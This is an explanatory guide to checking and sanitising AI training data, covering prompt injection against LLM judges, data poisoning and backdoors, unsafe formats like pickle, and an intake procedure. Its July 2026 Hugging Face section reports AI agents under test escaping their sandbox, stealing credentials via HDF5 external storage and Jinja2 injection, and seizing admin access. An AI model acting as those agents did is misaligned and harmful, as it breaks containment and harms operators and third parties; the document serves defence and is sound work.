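# Validating and sanitising data before it is used to train AI

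## What checks on training data are for, and what they can decide

AI models learn mostly from material that their developers did not write, such as web pages, shared datasets, customers' files and users' conversations. Some of it is broken, and a little may be malicious. Developers therefore check it before training, to protect the computers that handle it and to control what the model learns.

A *record* is one item of training data, such as a web page, a table row or a question with its answer. A *submission* is any file or record that the training team collects from the web, or that someone outside the team supplies, for use in training.

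### From submission to training run

*Pretraining* is a model's first, broad training on a very large corpus, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Fine-tuning* is later training on a smaller dataset for a specific purpose. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most developers pretrain on a web crawl that overlaps at least partly with Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of monthly web snapshots.

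*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, gives figures for how much web data its filters removed. The team started with 104 Common Crawl snapshots, from mid-2013 to late 2024. Dropping pages whose addresses contained banned words removed about 1% of the pool. The rule-based steps removed 76% in all, and a classifier that keeps English pages removed another 2.5%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the output of such pipelines as a single collection of cleaned, plain-text documents, with extra weight on sources such as Wikipedia and books. Most of this filtering is meant to improve quality and reduce cost, and a malicious page in good English can pass all of it.

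Web crawls are only one source of training data. The pretraining corpus in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) also draws on code repositories, PDF documents and synthetic text. Public datasets are another large source. The sharing platform Hugging Face hosts more than 100,000 of them, according to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025). Paid or volunteer contributors write example answers for fine-tuning or rank a model's answers. Customers upload their own files to fine-tune a hosted model.

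The last item on the list is stored user conversations. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), on what developers disclose about pretraining, includes a separate question about usage data from a developer's own products. Cleaning can remove much of this kind of data before training. For *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), researchers took 837,989 public chatbot conversations, removed duplicates, kept the English ones and filtered out queries that many users had pasted in from elsewhere, which left 301,396.

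These sources differ in how much a developer can learn about *provenance*, which means where data came from, who supplied it and what anyone has done to it since. A customer has an account and a contract, whereas a crawled page may have no known author and no earlier approved version to compare it with.

### Three targets of a payload

A *payload* is the part of a submission meant to cause an effect the recipient did not agree to. Which check can stop a payload depends on what the payload acts on.

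Some payloads act on the software that opens the file. In some formats, *deserialisation*, the rebuilding of program objects from a stored file, runs code, so loading a dataset can run a stranger's program. That program might only print a greeting on the operator's screen, but code that can do that can often copy passwords too. An intruder used a malicious dataset to steal credentials from Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026).

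Other payloads act on a language model that reads the record during preparation. Developers often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that rates or classifies records, and they also use language models to clean and summarise text. In the conversation study, a model read each remaining conversation in full and summarised what the user wanted. *Prompt injection* is text supplied as data that a language model obeys as an instruction. For example, a bread recipe might include a sentence asking any AI reader to reply in rhyme, and a judge that should return a quality score might return a couplet instead. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, attributes the weakness to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. *Control tokens* are reserved symbols that mark where a turn, role or document begins or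 ends in a language model's input, but a record may contain imitations of them.

A model that scores a corpus can be exposed to prompt injection, because it is itself a deployed model and the corpus is its input. Surveys usually classify prompt injection as a deployment risk, as *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does, which can lead a data team to overlook it.

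The remaining target is the model in training. *Data poisoning* means placing records in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A *backdoor* is planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. As a harmless example, suppose a set of gardening questions in which every answer about one invented flower ends with praise for teapots. The records open normally and contain no instructions to any reader. A model trained on enough of them may praise teapots whenever someone names the flower, and behave normally otherwise. Fendley and colleagues distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker also controls the training procedure and hands over a finished model. Checks on submissions address only data poisoning.

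### Attack and ordinary error

Most bad records are accidental. A supplier switches a column from miles to kilometres, an export cuts a file short, or an annotator swaps two labels. An attacker could cause any of these errors on purpose, and a range check or a label audit would flag them either way. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance written with partner agencies, treats third-party data as a risk whether the inaccuracy is accidental or malicious.

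The cause of a data problem matters more after a check has flagged it. A legal commentary on Mondaq argues against calling poor data quality "poisoning", because the two require different investigations, legal analysis and repairs. A team can *quarantine* a suspect batch, keeping it out of the training set until someone decides what to do with it, without first establishing whether the problem was deliberate.

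A filter's catch rate on annotators' mistakes overstates its protection against deliberate attacks, because those mistakes do not adapt to the filter. An attacker who can guess how the filter works will write records that pass it.

### When a check can be exact

*Validation* is testing data against stated rules and accepting or rejecting it. *Sanitisation* is changing or removing part of the data so that what remains can be used. MITRE's *CWE-20*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, offers the choice of rejecting input that breaks the specification or transforming it into something that conforms.

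Validation can be exact for some questions but not for others. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) treats the valid inputs to a program as a formal language, a set of strings defined by a grammar. The check is then a recogniser for that language. It is sound if it accepts only strings in the language, complete if it accepts all of them, and terminating if it always halts with an answer. A recogniser with all three properties always decides correctly whether an input is in the language.

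How much machinery this takes depends on the grammar:

- A regular language, such as dates in a fixed pattern of digits and hyphens, needs only a machine with a fixed amount of memory.
- A context-free language allows nesting, as when a list contains further lists, and needs a stack to keep track of what is still open. Regular expressions, the usual tool for hand-written filters, cannot check unlimited nesting.
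- A file format with a length field, where one value fixes the size of another part, is at least context-sensitive. An exact check remains possible but takes a stronger machine.
- For the most powerful class, no procedure can give a correct answer on every input, and a checker may run forever on a bad one.

Sassaman and colleagues class PDF as an undecidable format, partly because a PDF can contain JavaScript. This is a problem for developers who collect millions of PDFs. The solution is to accept a narrower range of inputs. For example, Dejector, a database guard from 2005, starts from a set of known-good queries, reduces the database's grammar to the rules that produce them, and generates a recogniser that rejects every other structure.

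A training team has an easier job because it can choose the format in which records enter the corpus. The format's *schema* is a written statement of the fields, types, allowed values and sizes that a record must have. JSON, a common text format for nested records, suits this purpose. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, by Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, calls JSON arguably the closest to what it recommends for exchanging complex objects.

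A schema can check more than syntax. In MITRE's example, "boat" is a well-formed string but an invalid entry where only colours belong. A list of the permitted colours is an *allowlist*, which rejects anything not on it. A *denylist* rejects only the inputs it lists. MITRE advises against relying on denylists alone because they will probably miss at least one bad input, though it finds them useful for spotting attacks.

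Exact checks have two limits. They test only the rule as written, so a false statement in a correctly typed field passes. Their results also hold only if the program that later uses the data interprets it as the checker did. Sassaman and colleagues describe web certificates whose name field contained a null character. The issuing authority read the whole name, while some browsers stopped at the null and read the name of a different site, which the applicant did not own.

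### When a check gives only odds

No formal grammar can separate true sentences from false ones, or text that will teach a model something harmful from text that won't. A record's effect depends on the rest of the corpus and on how the developer trains the model. Fendley and colleagues describe "clean-label" poisoning, in which every altered record would look correctly labelled to a human reviewer. They also describe triggers that are a sentence style or a topic, so there is no fixed string to search for.

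Developers answer such questions with a score and a threshold. The Olmo 3 team kept pages that met a threshold of 0.65 on its classifier's score for English. CCNet, an earlier corpus, used small language models trained on Wikipedia to measure how surprising each page was, and dropped the most surprising. That score measures how closely a page resembles Wikipedia, and a careful forger can imitate Wikipedia. NSA calls the filtering of malicious training data at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and declines to prescribe precise methods. That guidance dates from May 2025, but better tools would remove only part of the difficulty, because the question itself is hard to answer.

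Some exact checks help with narrower questions. For example, a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, shows whether the file has changed since a curator approved it. People still have to judge whether the curator was right to approve it.

Four measures describe a check that can err. *Recall* is the share of bad records that it catches. *Precision* is the share of flagged records that are bad. The *false positive rate* is the share of good records that it flags. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

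F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a check cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. An exact check has perfect recall and a false positive rate of zero when measured against its own rule.

These figures can look excellent while the filter is nearly useless for finding culprits. Take a corpus of 1 billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned, about the number that researchers have found enough to plant a backdoor. A filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate goes through it:

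- It flags 225 of the 250 poisoned documents and misses 25.
- It also flags 1% of the 999,999,750 good ones, or about 10 million.
- Precision is 225 divided by roughly 10,000,225, or about 0.002%. F1 is about 0.005%.

Only about one in 44,000 flagged documents is poisoned. A reviewer who spent a minute on each flagged document would need 19 years, working nonstop, to check them all. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 4.4 million.

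The same filter is far more precise on a customer's fine-tuning file of 10,000 records, 250 of them poisoned. It flags the same 225 poisoned records and only about 98 good ones, a precision of about 70%, and someone could read all the flagged records in a day. Precision is higher because bad records are 100,000 times more common in this file, and precision depends on that base rate as well as on the filter.

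The filter is still useful on the large corpus despite its low precision. A team that already discards three-quarters of its crawl can discard another 1% unread and remove most of the poisoned documents. But it can't treat a flag as evidence against whoever supplied the page, or assume that the 25 missed documents are too few to matter.

### The order of the checks

Teams first open the file in an isolated environment, then check its records against the schema and clean the characters and markup. A language model should read the text only after these steps, followed by statistical screens for poisoned records.

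This order matters for security because each stage relies on the one before it. A judge that reads uncleaned text may encounter imitation control tokens, and a schema test needs a file that some program has already parsed. Efficiency alone would not require this order. The rule-based filters in the Olmo 3 pipeline give the same result in any order, so it is more efficient to run the slow language classifier last. *LANGSEC explained in a few slogans*, a short statement of the formal-language approach, states the security rule as "Full Recognition Before Processing". It warns against scattering input checks through the code that acts on the input, because the program then works on data it has not finished checking.

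Checking that a file can be opened safely comes before all other checks, because code that runs when the file opens can change the filter, its report or the clean records stored beside it.

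## Opening untrusted files safely

In some formats, a file contains part of the instructions for deserialising it, and in others, it names additional files for the program to read.

### Formats that run code on loading

Pickle is Python's built-in format for storing objects. It can hold almost any Python object, so machine-learning researchers have long used it to exchange trained models. Some datasets are also stored as pickle files, including the Python version of CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small images.

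Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PICKLEBALL* that a pickle file is a small program. It consists of short instructions that an interpreter inside Python executes in order, keeping intermediate results on a stack. Some instructions put a simple value, such as "true" or "false", on the stack. Others import a Python function named in the file and call it with arguments that the file also supplies. When the program ends, Python returns the object on top of the stack as the loaded data.

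Function calls have a legitimate use here. An object that holds a large array may store only a file name and the name of a function that reads the array back in. But the format does not distinguish a function chosen by the object's author from one chosen by an attacker. If the file names a function that runs operating-system commands, Python will call it. The rest of the file can still build a usable dataset, so the person loading it may notice nothing. Security researchers have publicised this danger since 2011.

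Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, put the Python formats marshal, joblib, dill and cloudpickle in the same insecure class as pickle. A team that bans only files ending in ".pkl" can therefore still let in files in these other formats.

Dataset loading scripts were a more direct route. Hugging Face's *datasets* library, a Python package for downloading and opening datasets, used to let a dataset's owner include a Python script to load unusual file types. The library ran the script by default when a user requested the dataset.

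Zhao and colleagues measured how often people abused this. Their tool, MalHug, extracted each loading script, searched it for risky functions, traced how data flowed through them and compared the result with known attack patterns. It ran for more than three months on a Hugging Face mirror at Ant Group, a Chinese financial company, covering 176,000 datasets and 705,000 models. It found 9 malicious dataset scripts and 91 malicious models. Some opened a remote connection to the attacker, and others stole browser passwords or collected system details.

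That is about one dataset in 20,000 and one model in 7,700. Both are minimum figures, since MalHug could count only what it detected. The dataset figure also understates the risk of running a script, because many of the 176,000 datasets contained no script. Kellas and colleagues cite a finding that the rate of malicious model uploads to Hugging Face rose fivefold from one year to the next.

Version 4.0 of the library, released in 2025, removed loading scripts altogether. This closed the attack route that MalHug had measured but left open others that don't involve a script.

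### Templates and references to other files

A dataset without a script still needs configuration, usually a short text file that lists the data files and says how to divide them. This file can also be a risk, because some loaders pass parts of it through a template engine such as Jinja2, which is common in Python. A template engine fills in placeholders in a text. A placeholder can stand for a simple value, such as a name in a letter, or contain an expression that the engine evaluates.

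Filling in a Jinja2 template is safe enough when the developer writes the template and a stranger supplies a value, such as a name. If the stranger writes the template, its expressions run on the developer's machine and may reach Python's own functions. Jinja2 has a sandboxed mode meant to prevent this. CIRCL (2025), a Luxembourg incident-response centre, lists a flaw, fixed in version 3.1.6, that let anyone who controlled a template escape the sandbox and run arbitrary Python code. A training team has little reason to evaluate templates from submissions, even in a sandbox.

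Other formats can point to data outside the file. HDF5, a format for large scientific arrays, has a feature called external raw storage, which lets one file describe an array whose numbers are stored in a second file that it names. The feature dates back to HDF5 1.0.0, according to *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* by The HDF Group, which maintains the format. The HDF5 library reads the second file with the permissions of the program that called it.

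Some data formats let a file refer to data stored at another path. This is convenient on a scientist's own computer, because a large instrument recording can stay where it is. But on a server that opens untrusted files, the submitter chooses the path, and the read succeeds if the server has permission to read the file there. A dataset of rainfall measurements could therefore contain the server's passwords when loaded, even if no code from the submission ran.

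File names and links can cause similar trouble. OSV's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, concerns datasets made up of a folder of files and a list of their names. The *datasets* library did not check that each name stayed inside the folder, so a crafted name could lead it to a file elsewhere on the machine. OSV's *CVE-2026-65010* (2026) concerns symbolic links, which are file-system entries that redirect to another location. The library followed these links when unpacking archives, so a local attacker who planted one in the right place could make it write outside the intended folder. Both flaws affected versions up to 5.0.0, which came well after the removal of scripts.

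### Compressed files that expand without limit

Opening a compressed file can itself do damage. DEFLATE, the method behind most ZIP and gzip files, can shrink very repetitive data by a factor of about 1,000. A 10-megabyte upload can therefore expand to about 10 gigabytes and fill the memory or disk of the machine that unpacks it. If an archive contains other archives, the expansion factors of each layer multiply.

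The program that unpacks an archive has to count the bytes as they come out and stop at a fixed limit. A limit on upload size does not prevent a small archive from expanding to a huge size, and the expanded size given in the archive's header may be false because the submitter wrote the header. The program should also limit the number of files and refuse archives inside archives.

The same care applies to formats that people don't usually think of as archives. Parquet, a common format for large tables, compresses its columns internally, and a small PNG image can decode to billions of pixels.

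### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face runs a service that opens uploaded datasets and returns their first rows to anyone who asks. In July 2026, AI agents got in through the service's *workers*, the processes that open the datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model finds and exploits software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents escaped the test environment, reached the internet and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions.

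According to the security company Elastic, the agents first tried to make a worker fetch data from the cloud's internal metadata service, from which a rented server can obtain its credentials. An allowlist of web addresses blocked those requests. The agents then turned to files on the worker's disk, which such a list does not cover.

On 11 July an agent published a dataset that used HDF5 external storage to point at local files. A worker opened those files and returned their contents through the service's normal output, as if they were rows of data. The contents included the worker's environment variables, which held its passwords and access tokens. According to OpenAI's report, the agent ran no operating-system commands at this stage.

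Later the same day, the agents achieved code execution by putting a Jinja2 expression in a configuration file that describes where the pieces of a dataset are. The worker evaluated the expression outside any sandbox, which let an agent run its own commands. Callahan (2026), in *The Hugging Face Breach Was Not a Prompt Injection Problem*, reports that the expression was in a field meant for a numeric offset. If so, checking that the field contained an integer before passing it to the template engine would have blocked this route.

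Hugging Face's two accounts describe the file-reading route differently. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, mentions "two code-execution paths": a "remote-code dataset loader" and a template injection. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July. Its summary, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes an HDF5 read that returned the contents of local files, followed by a template injection that ran code.

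The later version is more credible. Hugging Face wrote the earlier one within days of the attack, while its assessment was still under way. OpenAI's report is consistent with the later version. Heber (2026), the HDF Group's executive director, also supports it, writing that HDF5 did not execute any code supplied by the attacker.

Banning loading scripts was not enough to keep the agents out. The *datasets* library had already dropped these scripts the year before, but the agents got a worker's credentials from a data file and a configuration instead. Someone choosing defences from the first disclosure might wrongly conclude that banning remote code would have been enough.

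#### What the agents reached

Most of the damage came after the file had taken effect. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 production workers, gained full control of at least one of the underlying machines, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code in one worker to having administrative access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. One reason, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, was that a credential shared between clusters had administrator rights because of an old configuration mistake.

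Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Its investigators concluded that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to ExploitGym and a related benchmark called CyberGym. The agents also read operational records of search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets, and its published software was clean. The agents opened a draft change to a private code repository, but nobody merged it.

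The agents also used account credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. A submission from a known account may therefore come from someone else, which limits the usefulness of checking provenance at intake.

#### What Hugging Face changed

Hugging Face closed both routes, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes. Heber notes that Hugging Face fixed the HDF5 problem by changing how its own software treats external references. The HDF5 library had behaved as documented, so updating it would not have helped. According to noze, Hugging Face also blocked its workers' access to cloud metadata. Callahan adds that it replaced the shared credential with a separate one for each cluster.

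skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face calling the underlying weaknesses familiar: unsafe dataset processing, exposed cloud metadata, overly broad access and long-lived credentials. Only the first concerns how a program opens a file. The others determined how much an intruder could do from inside the worker.

### Choosing formats that hold only data

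The easiest defence is to use a file format that cannot express code. JSON has only text, numbers, true and false values, an empty value, lists and named fields. Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022 for model weights, holds arrays of numbers and little else, and has had independent security audits.

Zhao and colleagues sorted 15 formats by their exposure to code injection. They rated JSON, MessagePack, Safetensors and NumPy's array format as secure, along with two model formats, GGUF and ONNX. Kellas and colleagues are more cautious about ONNX because some of its operations could be abused in specific settings, though nobody had observed a real attack.

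A rating like this is a good start for an allowlist of formats, but it covers only the danger it was designed to measure. HDF5 got a middling rating because some models stored in it contain small pieces of code. The rating did not account for the feature that exposed Hugging Face's passwords, because that feature involves no code.

Safety also depends on the loading settings. A NumPy array file can contain pickled objects, which can run code when loaded. Current versions of NumPy refuse to load these objects unless the programmer allows it, so one careless option in a loading script can remove that protection.

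### Allowlists and denylists for pickle

Some teams can't avoid pickle, and research on loading it safely gives the best available comparison of allowlists with denylists. The figures from Kellas and colleagues all concern model files, so they aren't rates for datasets, although the mechanism is the same.

In March 2025, 44.9% of the Hugging Face model repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained pickle files. Some of those also offered a Safetensors copy, but 21% had only pickle.

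#### Scanners

A *scanner* reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and looks for functions on a denylist. It fails if the attacker uses a dangerous function that isn't on the list, or reaches a listed one indirectly through something harmless. Kellas and colleagues built a test model for each of these attacks, and both got past two leading scanners. In their main evaluation, scanners also missed models already known to be malicious.

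Scanners also raise false alarms. Hugging Face's scanner flagged a model with over a million downloads that finds names in English text. The researchers established that it was harmless by reading through its operations and then the source code of the library that made it, which few users will do for every download.

#### Restricted loaders

A *restricted loader* runs the file's instructions but blocks calls to any function that isn't on an allowlist. PyTorch, the most widely used framework for training models, has used one by default since version 2.6.

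The list can block harmless files, because some need functions that aren't on it. Kellas and colleagues were able to analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model would not load under PyTorch's default list. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

Only 36 functions were responsible, many of them from major libraries such as NumPy. Users can extend the list to allow these functions, but PyTorch leaves each user to work out which additions are safe. Some library maintainers have instead switched off the restricted loader so that their models keep working, which leaves their users relying on scanners again.

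#### A list for each library

PickleBall, a tool built by Kellas and colleagues, tries to tailor the allowlist to the library that produced a model. It analyses the library's source code to find which kinds of object the library stores and which functions it needs to restore them. When someone loads a model from that library, PickleBall permits those functions and blocks the rest.

The researchers tested PickleBall on 336 models, 84 of them malicious, including both real and synthetic examples. It stopped all 84. It loaded 79.8% of the 252 benign models and refused the other 51. PyTorch's loader accepted 22% fewer benign models than PickleBall. PickleBall added about 2.6% to loading time.

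A perfect score on 84 files would be only modest evidence for a scanner, since the next attacker could write something different. It is stronger evidence for an allowlist like PickleBall, which blocks any function the library doesn't need, whether or not anyone has seen it in an attack. An attacker could still combine permitted functions in a harmful way, as the researchers acknowledge, but that is considerably harder.

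The choice is easier for training data than for models. Losing one benign model in five is a serious problem if the team needs one of those models. But text, numbers and images can be stored without arbitrary Python objects, so a data team can refuse pickle files and ask the supplier to export the data again in another format. If an old dataset exists only as pickle, the team can load it once with a restricted loader on an isolated machine, convert it, and keep the converted copy. It is still worth scanning refused files, because a hit is a reason to check what else came from the same supplier.

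### Checks that run at the wrong moment

Several Hugging Face libraries have a setting called *trust_remote_code*, which is supposed to stop a downloaded repository from running its own code unless the user agrees. It only works if the program checks it before running any of the repository's code.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that researchers at Zafran Security found three flaws in Diffusers, a library for image-generating models. In each, the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another. One flaw let an attacker get code past the check by changing the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between two downloads, after the check had approved the earlier version. Hugging Face fixed the flaws by moving the check to the step that loads the code.

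Transformers, its main library for language models, had a milder form of the problem. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Note VU#456290* (2026) says affected versions saved a repository's Python file to disk before asking for consent. The user still had to agree before the file could run.

These flaws concern models, but a dataset pipeline can make the same mistake by checking a file at its web address and then downloading it again for training. It is safer to download the file once, check the local copy and open that same copy. However, one of the Diffusers variants bypassed the check even when loading from a local copy. A team that never needs remote code should use software that cannot run it, such as current versions of the *datasets* library, which cannot run loading scripts.

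### Isolating the worker

Format rules cannot protect against unknown bugs in the program that reads the file. OpenAI's report mentions one such bug. Besides external storage, an agent used another HDF5 technique, which made a worker return a piece of its own memory. A ban on external references would not have stopped this technique. The remaining defence is to open files in an environment where a successful attack gains very little.

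The HDF Group's *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability* recommends giving workers minimal access to the file system and keeping them away from credentials and sensitive source code. The access of a worker that converts training data can be restricted further. It only needs to read one submission and write to one empty folder, and it does not need an account on any other system. Its memory, disk space and running time need limits. The operator can destroy the worker after each submission so that nothing left behind affects the next one.

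Cutting off the network is important, but it would not have prevented the first leak at Hugging Face, because the worker returned the stolen passwords through its normal output, where the agent read them. In a training pipeline, the same trick could put a company's passwords into the corpus, where a model might learn to repeat them. So credentials have to be kept off the worker, even if it has no internet connection.

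Exceptions to isolation deserve the most suspicion. OpenAI's test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet, but it gave them a service for installing software packages. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get out. OpenAI later put every workload in this research environment in its own small virtual machine, initially blocked all outgoing connections, and removed the package service. A data team can avoid needing such a service by installing all the necessary software before the worker receives any submission.

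Monitoring helps when isolation fails. Elastic recommends an alert when a data-processing worker unexpectedly starts a command shell or a download program. This works well for conversion workers because a normal job starts only a few programs, so the operator can list them and treat any others as suspicious.

### An intake procedure

Put together, these defences give a fixed sequence for every submission, whoever sent it. A team can quarantine what fails at any step.

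1. **Limit size and type.** Set maximum sizes for the upload, the expanded contents and each file, and a maximum number of files. Identify the type from the file's first bytes as well as its name, and refuse the file if they disagree. The limits on expanded contents have to apply while the worker is unpacking.

2. **Accept only listed formats.** A short list might contain plain text, JSON, CSV, Parquet and two or three image formats. Refuse pickle and scripts. Read configuration as fixed fields with fixed types, and never pass it to a template engine.

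3. **Refuse references to anything outside the submission.** These include HDF5 external storage and external links, virtual datasets that draw on other files, and plugins that load on demand. In archives, refuse symbolic links and any path that leads out of the folder. The HDF Group advises inspecting such references without following them. Even an inspection means parsing an untrusted file, so it belongs inside the isolated worker.

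4. **Convert the data in the isolated worker.** Read the values and write them to a new file in one standard format, instead of copying the original. Anything the new format can't express disappears in the process, including stored code and references to other files.

5. **Hash the result.** Compute the hash outside the worker, and store it with a hash of the original and the version of the conversion software. Each training job can then confirm that it is reading exactly the file that passed.

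Suppose a birdwatching club sends a ZIP archive with 40,000 written sightings in JSON, some photographs and an HDF5 file of birdsong. The team accepts the JSON and the photographs. HDF5 isn't on the list of accepted formats, so the team either asks the club for ordinary audio files or makes an exception. If it makes an exception, the worker checks the file for external storage before reading any sound. It may well find some, for the innocent reason that a member kept the recordings in a separate folder. The team still refuses the file and asks for one that contains all its own data.

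The procedure takes some effort, and suppliers will find parts of it annoying. It is harder to apply to a large web crawl, because a team can't ask millions of strangers to export their PDFs again. The team then has to accept a complicated format and rely more on the isolated worker, which passes on only the extracted text.

If a malicious file takes control of the worker converting it, the worker can write false output. A hash won't detect this, because it only shows whether the output has changed since it was hashed. A separate process that never touches the original file therefore has to test the converted records against the schema before they go any further.

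## Writing a schema and testing each batch

Some schema rules apply to each record by itself, and others to everything a supplier sends at once.

### The parts of a schema

For each field, a schema sets:

- presence: whether every record must have the field, or only a certain share of them
- type: text, a whole number, a time, true or false
- number of values: exactly one, or a list with a minimum and maximum length
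- allowed values: a list of permitted entries, a range or a pattern
- length: a limit in characters or, for text that a language model will train on, in tokens

Some rules cover several fields at once. For example, a birdwatching trip's end time can't be earlier than its start time, though each may be valid by itself.

A schema should also reject any field it doesn't list, because the training program might act on that field. Together AI's *Data preparation*, a guide for customers of a fine-tuning service, describes an optional "weight" field that multiplies a record's influence on training. A team that passed strangers' records to such a service without checking them would let each supplier decide how much its own records count.

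JSON Schema is a common standard for writing these rules. *Lit2Vec* (2026), which describes a corpus of chemistry papers, uses it to give every record a pass or a fail, with a flag that names the broken rule. The same record always gets the same result. JSON Schema covers everything in the list above except token counts. It can't compare two times or require the speakers in a conversation to alternate, so a short program has to test those rules.

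### A table row

Suppose the birdwatching club's sightings have the following schema, plus a rule that the end time must be later than the start time.

| Field | Presence | Type and number of values | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| species | required | one text value | one of the 412 names on the club's list |
| count | required | one whole number | 1 to 5,000 |
| start, end | required | one time each | 00:00 to 23:59 |
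| observers | required | 1 to 6 text values | up to 80 characters each |
| notes | optional | one text value | up to 1,000 characters |

Ana reports two kingfishers, seen between 07:10 and 08:40, with the note "on the post by the weir". Her record passes. Each of these changes would make it fail:

| Change | Reason for failure |
|---|---|
| count is the word "two" | wrong type |
| count is 0 | below the range |
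| species is "kingfsher" | not on the list |
| observers is an empty list | too few values |
| end is 06:40 | earlier than the start |
| the record has a "weight" field | field not in the schema |

The lower limit on the count also helps catch missing data, because some software writes 0 where a value is absent. Biessmann, Golebiowski and colleagues warn in *Automated Data Validation in Machine Learning Systems* that missing values often pass later checks once they have been replaced with valid ones.

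Having the checker convert values to the right type, instead of refusing them, is risky when the conversion involves a guess. Biessmann and colleagues cite a finding that Excel's automatic conversions had left errors in about a fifth of papers in leading genomics journals.

A sighting of 400 kingfishers at one weir would pass, because the limit of 5,000 has to allow for flocks of starlings. A separate limit for each species would catch that error, but no schema would catch Ana reporting two kingfishers when she saw one.

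### A chat record

A fine-tuning record for a chat model usually contains a list of messages, each with a role and some text. A reasonable schema permits the roles "system", "user" and "assistant". A system message may come first, then user and assistant messages alternate, ending with one from the assistant. Every message must contain something other than spaces, and the record may have at most 4,096 tokens.

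Take a record in which the user asks how long to boil an egg and the assistant answers that eight minutes gives a firm yolk. It passes, but these variants fail:

| Change | Reason for failure |
|---|---|
| the assistant's role is "bot" | role not on the allowlist |
| the user sends two messages in a row | roles do not alternate |
| the record ends with another question from the user | last message is not the assistant's |
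| the answer is three spaces | empty answer |
| the user pastes in a whole cookbook | more than 4,096 tokens |
| a "text" field appears beside the messages | field not in the schema |

Rejecting an overlong record is better than cutting it short, because the cut may remove the answer. The checker should also count tokens the same way the model does. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a tool for preparing fine-tuning data, by default counts each piece of text between spaces as a token. Chinese is not normally written with spaces between words, so a long Chinese answer may count as a single token. It could then pass a maximum length check or fail a minimum one by mistake.

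The rules depend on the training service. AWS's *Preparing data for SFT on Amazon Nova 2*, a guide to fine-tuning Amazon's models, puts the system message in a separate field, whereas Together AI puts it at the start of the message list. A file that is valid for one service can therefore fail at the other. When a record shows a model using a tool, such as a stock lookup, AWS also requires each tool result to refer to an earlier call, and no two results may refer to the same call.

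Together AI rejects files that fit two of its formats, such as those with both "text" and "messages" fields. This is sensible because a checker might test one field while training uses the other. The check on the customer's computer covers only the encoding, JSON syntax, number of lines and file size. Tests for roles and other dataset rules run on the server after the upload, so a file that passes the first check may still be invalid.

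### Testing a whole batch

A *batch* is a set of records that arrive together, such as one supplier's delivery or one day's data. A batch can be wrong even if every record in it is valid. For instance, if all 40,000 of the club's sightings are of kingfishers, the export probably went wrong.

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that Google built to catch such problems. Hundreds of product teams used it to check several petabytes of data a day. Google released the software as TensorFlow Data Validation (TFDV).

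TFDV computes statistics for each field in the batch, such as how many records have it and which values occur. It then compares these statistics with the schema and reports every mismatch. TensorFlow's guide gives the example of a payment column in which under 1% of the values are "Prcard", a type that isn't on the allowed list. If "Prcard" is an error, the team fixes the data. If it is a legitimate new payment type, TFDV can propose adding it to the schema. Once the team adds it, later batches containing it pass.

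TFDV can also draft a schema from a sample of data. TensorFlow strongly advises reviewing the draft, because the software may miss things an expert knows. When the data is untrusted, the review is also a security measure, because a schema drafted from a supplier's file will accept most of what the supplier put in it. Approving the proposed edits automatically would be just as bad as skipping the review, since a supplier could then add a new value to the allowlist by sending it.

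The Google system also tests the training code by generating artificial records that satisfy the schema and running the code on them. Suppose the schema allows a count of zero, but the code takes the logarithm of the count, which is undefined at zero. The run fails, and the team learns that the code relies on a rule missing from the schema. The team can then change either the schema or the code. This method works best when violating an assumption causes a visible error, since code that computes a wrong number without failing may seem to have succeeded.

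The system mainly found ordinary bugs. In one Google product, a text field was in lower case in the live data but contained capitals in the training data, so the model treated the same word as two different values. Converting the training data to lower case measurably improved the model. Another team was moving its pipeline to a new platform when the system flagged many training records that lacked certain fields. The cause was a bug in the code that produced the data.

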